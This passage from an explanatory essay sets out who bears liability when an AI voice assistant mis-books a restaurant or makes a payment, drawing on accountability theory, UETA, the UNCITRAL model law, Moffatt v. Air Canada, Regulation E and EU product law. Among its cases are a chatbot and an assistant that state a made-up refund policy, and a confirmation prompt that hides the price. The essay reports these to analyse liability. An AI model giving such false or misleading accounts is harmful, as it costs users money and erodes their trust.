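| Model supplier | Replaces the recogniser without notice, and the new version scores misheard numbers as certain | The assistant company, which can then claim from the supplier |
| Calendar provider | Stores 19:15 as Berlin time although the tool call specified London | The calendar provider |
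| Payment firm | Charges £400 on a token with a £49.99 limit | The payment firm |
| Restaurant | Confirms the table, then gives it to someone else | The restaurant |

These cases are fairly easy because one party made a clear mistake. In a harder case, every part meets its specification, but the assistant still books the only restaurant the user ruled out. The recogniser drops the "not", but its supplier promised only an average word error rate below 6%, and a single wrong word in this request is consistent with that. The language model receives a request for Luigi's and writes a correct tool call for it. The assistant doesn't ask for approval because the user has given it standing permission for deposits under £50. The payment firm charges £40, Luigi's confirms, and the calendar provider stores the right time.

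The assistant company is the most responsible, because it connected a speech recogniser that gets some words wrong to a program that spends money, and it let the standing permission cover any restaurant. The user agreed to that permission but could not have known how often the recogniser misses the word "not".

### Many hands and moral crumple zones

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this problem long before voice assistants. Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, identified four barriers to holding people accountable for what computers do. After the booking at Luigi's, a user might meet all four in the replies to a complaint. (The replies are invented.)

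| Barrier | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Many hands | "Several companies worked on this, and none of them caused it alone." |
| Bugs | "All speech recognition makes some mistakes." |
| Blaming the computer | "The AI misunderstood you." |
| Owning software without accepting liability | "Our terms don't guarantee accurate results." |

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies these barriers to machine learning. One barrier is "bugs", a word the paper says developers can use to shrug off responsibility. They can use a promised error rate the same way, because it lets them treat the lost "not" as a normal result.

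The problem of many hands explains why nobody takes the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the blame can instead fall on one person who had little control. The term compares a human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and its designers.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off the backup cooling pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in one crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident.

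Her aircraft example is even closer to the case of a voice assistant. Under the certification rules she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take control. Research shows that people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency, but if the handover fails, the rules leave only the pilot to blame. An assistant company could similarly define its assistant as working correctly whenever it has asked the user to confirm.

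The public sometimes blames the machine rather than its operator, as it did after a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also had no sign of a malfunction except patients' reports of pain. The case is a good argument for saving traces, because an early investigation can establish what the user could have known before people decide whom to blame.

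Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, but she warns that people who believe an accident was their own fault may not use their legal rights.

### When the user said "yes"

Suppose the user asks for a restaurant table with a deposit under fifteen pounds, and the speech model transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty". The assistant asks, "Harbour Kitchen has a table for four at 7:15 on Friday the 15th, and the deposit is within your limit. Shall I book it?" The user says yes and pays £40.

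The company's log now contains an approval, so the user appears to have made the decision, but they never heard the price. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, the user had the final say but was acting on wrong information.

There is still a serious case for holding users to their approvals. Only the user knows what they wanted, and the approval is often the last chance to catch an error. A restaurant can't hear the user's conversation with the assistant, so it has to be able to rely on the booking it receives. If users could cancel without penalty by claiming that they had misunderstood, some would reserve several tables and drop the ones they didn't want. Companies might also stop asking users for approval if it never made them responsible for the result.

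That argument is convincing when the assistant has said "forty pounds" and the user has agreed to it. It fails when the assistant's question was misleading, so an approval should count only for details that the assistant presented clearly. Even a clear approval shouldn't excuse the company completely. Anthropic's testers rarely rejected a dangerous command, and a company that knows this can't treat every "yes" as proof that the booking was right.

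The user may also have different rights against different parties. The restaurant did nothing wrong and can reasonably keep the £40 under its refund rules, while the user claims the same amount from the assistant company.

### Does the booking bind the user?

In most of the United States, an AI assistant and a business's software can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. This rule comes from section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, by the law firm Proskauer, lists New York as the only state that hasn't adopted the act. Texas enacted section 14 as *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 322.014*, so the rule applies there when a user books a restaurant through an assistant and the restaurant's software accepts. The act's drafters reasoned that the intention to make a contract comes from programming and using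 the machine.

One of the error rules in Section 10 lets people cancel a transaction made by mistake. In the West Virginia Legislature's version, *§39A-1-10. Effect of change or error*, the rule applies to an individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent. The individual can avoid the result if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error, and if they report it promptly, return anything they received and have not benefited from it. A contract can't remove this right.

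The rule covers only mistakes by people, so users of a voice assistant can get less protection when they speak correctly than when they misspeak. If the assistant belongs to the shop, as Alexa does when someone buys from Amazon, a user who says "fifty" but means "fifteen" may be able to cancel. But if the user says "fifteen" and the assistant transcribes it as "fifty", the user made no error and has to rely on the general law of mistake, which is less predictable. The rule also doesn't help when the assistant acts for the user and makes its own error while dealing with a restaurant.

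A confirmation screen usually removes the user's right to cancel under this rule, because it gives them a chance to correct the error. UETA's drafters wanted businesses to add such screens. The rule doesn't specify whether a screen that hides the price gives the user a real chance to correct the error, and the user has a good argument that it doesn't.

Under another part of section 10, if both sides have agreed to run a security check for changes to records and only one does, that side can avoid the effect of a change that the other side's check would have caught. A restaurant that agreed to compare signed checkouts but didn't might lose a contract this way.

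For the London booking, a court would mainly apply ordinary contract law, because English law has no equivalent of UETA. UK regulations from 2002 allow consumers to cancel some online orders if the seller gave them no way to correct input errors. The better-known 14-day right to cancel an online purchase doesn't cover catering on a specific date, so it wouldn't get the deposit back.

The newest international text is the Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), which the United Nations commission on trade law adopted in July 2024 and later published with a detailed guide. It has no legal force until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, an automated system's action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. This applies even if the result was unexpected.

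The guide lists several factors for identifying that person, including who deployed the system, who controlled it and who benefited. For the dinner, these factors conflict, because the assistant company controls the software but the user asked for the table and will eat there. The user is more likely to be that person, because the guide distinguishes using a system from operating it as a service.

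Under Article 8, an optional exception, the restaurant can't rely on a booking if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the restaurant knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. The table applies these two conditions to three mistakes by the assistant.

| Booking | Could the user have expected it? | Should the restaurant have noticed? | Can the restaurant rely on it? |
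|---|---|---|---|
| Friday the 8th instead of the 15th | Probably not | No | Yes |
| £40 deposit when the user's limit was £15 | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Twelve identical bookings in one minute | No | Yes | Only on the one the user wanted |

Article 8 therefore helps with absurd bookings but does little for the plausible ones that a misheard word usually produces. UNCITRAL's starting point is that a party using an automated system bears the risk of its output. It leaves any claim the user has against the system's supplier to other law.

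### Does a company have to stand by what its assistant says?

The best-known ruling on this question is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The answer linked to a page with the actual policy, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt paid full price for two flights, applied within a week and got no refund.

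Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or from a chatbot. It also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded the customer, Moffatt, 650.88 Canadian dollars, the difference between the fare paid and the reduced fare, plus interest and fees.

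Moffatt's claim against Air Canada was for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that relying on this information was reasonable and caused a loss. The case would be very similar if Harbour Kitchen's own chatbot wrongly told the user that the deposit was refundable until Friday, and the user cancelled on Thursday and lost £40.

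If the user's own assistant invents the refund deadline, the case is less like Moffatt's, because the assistant company doesn't sell the table. The company might also argue that users should check the restaurant's terms. But the user has no more reason to distrust the assistant than Moffatt had to distrust the chatbot, and the company offers the assistant so that users don't have to visit the restaurant's website.

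The ruling has limited authority because it comes from a small-claims tribunal, and courts elsewhere don't have to follow it. Moffatt also had a screenshot of the false answer, while a user of a voice assistant usually has no such record. A spoken promise is lost unless the company has saved it, and the company may have the only copy.

### Who bears the cost of an unwanted payment?

In the United States, Regulation E limits how much people lose through unauthorised electronic transfers from their bank accounts, including debit-card payments. *12 C.F.R. Part 205*, an older version of the regulation with much the same wording as the current one, defines a transfer as unauthorised only if somebody else started it without actual authority and the account holder received no benefit. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the account holder gave the "access device" to the person who made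 it, unless the account holder had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau defines an access device broadly, as a card, code or other means of access to an account.

Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) applies this exception to AI agents. In the law firm's view, a user who hands over their credentials has authorised the payments that follow, even if the agent goes beyond what the user intended. The firm considers disputes between users and their banks largely settled, and expects the real risk to be in disputes between users and the company behind the agent.

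After a symposium with banks, merchants, technology companies and consumer advocates, the Consumer Bankers Association concluded that the existing rules have "an uncertain application" to payments by agents. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks may end up underwriting agents' mistakes without realising it, and notes that Regulation E covers "incorrect" transfers as well as unauthorised ones. A bank would probably argue that a $50 payment was correct if it matched the instruction the bank received, whatever the user had told the assistant.

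Goodwin's reading fits a stored card best. It fits a single-use token for one restaurant and at most $50 less clearly, because the user hasn't handed over general access to the account. But a payment inside those limits still looks authorised, so the user who said "fifteen" would probably lose against the bank in either case. The exception also means that someone who stops trusting an assistant should tell the bank as well as delete the app, because the assistant's payments may otherwise still count as authorised.

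Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains that a bank can pass part of the loss from an unauthorised transfer to the customer only if it has already told the customer about their liability and whom to notify. Regulation E doesn't protect every kind of payment. It would probably not have helped the woman whose agent bought a bikini with store credit, since the money didn't come from a bank account.

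Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 and the EU directive they implemented, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. If the payer denies consenting, the bank has to show that the payment was authenticated, and a record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The payer may have to bear up to £35 of the loss in the UK or €50 in the EU, and much more if they were grossly negligent.

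A London user whose assistant paid a deposit without asking has a better argument for a refund than an American user would. The argument is weaker if the user gave the assistant standing permission, and weaker still if they approved a £40 payment with a fingerprint. The bank might also claim that the user was grossly negligent by giving the assistant their card's security details.

Card companies run their own dispute systems on top of these laws. Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, reports that Visa added duties for agent platforms to its rules in October 2026 but didn't create separate dispute rules for purchases by agents.

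### Defective software and AI law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which member states apply through national law, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation for harm from defective software without proving that the developer was careless. The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the whole product, so in principle a user could claim from the assistant company or from the supplier of the speech recogniser.

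But the directive wouldn't cover the £40 lost on the dinner deposit, because it excludes purely financial losses. It compensates people for injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of personal data. It could apply if the assistant dropped the "no" from "no nuts" and the meal made someone ill, or if it deleted years of family photographs. The directive doesn't bind the UK, where the main statute dates from 1987 and its application to software is uncertain.

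The EU's AI Act is mainly about preventing harm and doesn't give the user compensation. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, not to restaurant bookings. Two lighter duties apply to an ordinary assistant. Its developer must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, which matters if the assistant phones the restaurant. The supplier of a general-purpose language model must give technical documentation to companies that build on it. This could help the assistant's developer choose suitable tests, but it doesn't help the user find out why a particular booking went wrong.

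An EU proposal on AI liability would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI systems, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Chargeflow reports that a proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, has an article on consumer contracts made by AI agents. It would require disclosure of conflicts of interest and settings that let consumers control the agent, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it, so the details could change considerably.

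### What terms of service can change

An assistant's terms of service may assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. Under the UNCITRAL model law, a procedure the parties have agreed on takes priority, so a platform's rules could attribute every order from an account to the account holder. A company might also use its terms to cap its liability at a small sum or tell users to check all results.

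Such terms have limits. Contracts can't remove UETA's right to correct errors. In the UK, a company that charges for a service can't exclude its duty to use reasonable care and skill, and unfair terms don't bind consumers. Users of a free assistant may have a weaker claim. A company must also produce the terms it relies on. Air Canada told the tribunal that its conditions of carriage protected it but never supplied the relevant part, so this defence failed.

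Before letting an assistant pay for things, a user should check in the terms who counts as the seller, whether the company refunds mistaken orders, how quickly the user has to report one, and how long the company keeps the recording, which may be the only evidence.

### Comparing the remedies

There are four main ways to deal with the gaps.

| Remedy | What it would do for the user | Main weakness |
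|---|---|---|
| One accountable provider | The user claims from the assistant company, whichever part failed | A small company may have to pay for a large supplier's mistake |
| Duty to share traces | The user can see what the assistant heard, did and asked | Traces contain other people's data, and don't pay anyone back |
| Incident reporting | A fault that affects many users comes to light sooner | It comes too late for the first users |
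| Insurance | The user gets paid even if the company can't afford it | An insured company may take less care |

Making one provider accountable helps an ordinary user most. Otherwise, the user has to work out whether the recogniser or the language model dropped the word "not", and paying an expert to read the trace could easily cost more than the £40 deposit. The assistant company can refund the deposit and later recover the money from a supplier, if their contract allows it.

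It is fair to object that a developer with ten employees can't dictate terms to the supplier of a leading language model. But the user has even less influence over that supplier, and the developer can at least add a check before payments, choose another model or lower the spending limit. The rule should have exceptions. The restaurant should pay if it gives away a confirmed table, and the user should pay if they clearly changed their mind.

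A duty to share traces would make the first remedy work better, because both sides could see whether the assistant or the user was wrong. UNCITRAL considered a rule on disclosing information but left the matter to other laws. In its guide, it lists operation logs as an example of useful information but acknowledges that they may be hard to get from an outside supplier. The EU's Product Liability Directive goes further: a court can order a company to disclose evidence, and presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses. A similar presumption for small claims would give assistant companies a good reason to keep their traces. The user should receive only the part of the trace about their own request, with Priya's address and other people's voices removed.

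Incident reporting would catch faults that no single complaint reveals. One user whose assistant heard "fifty" instead of "fifteen" looks careless, but five hundred such reports in the week after a supplier replaced its speech recogniser would point to the new version as the likely cause. It makes sense to require reports only for payments made without approval, private data sent to the wrong person, and errors that recur across many accounts, because a public register of every wrong booking would be excessive.

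Whether insurance is practical depends on how reliable the assistant already is. In the earlier example, the average loss was £4 per booking, which few people would pay to have a table reserved. If only 1% of bookings went wrong, the average would fall to £0.50. An insurer would also need traces and incident reports to estimate how often bookings go wrong, so insurance is more realistic as an addition to the other three remedies than as a substitute.
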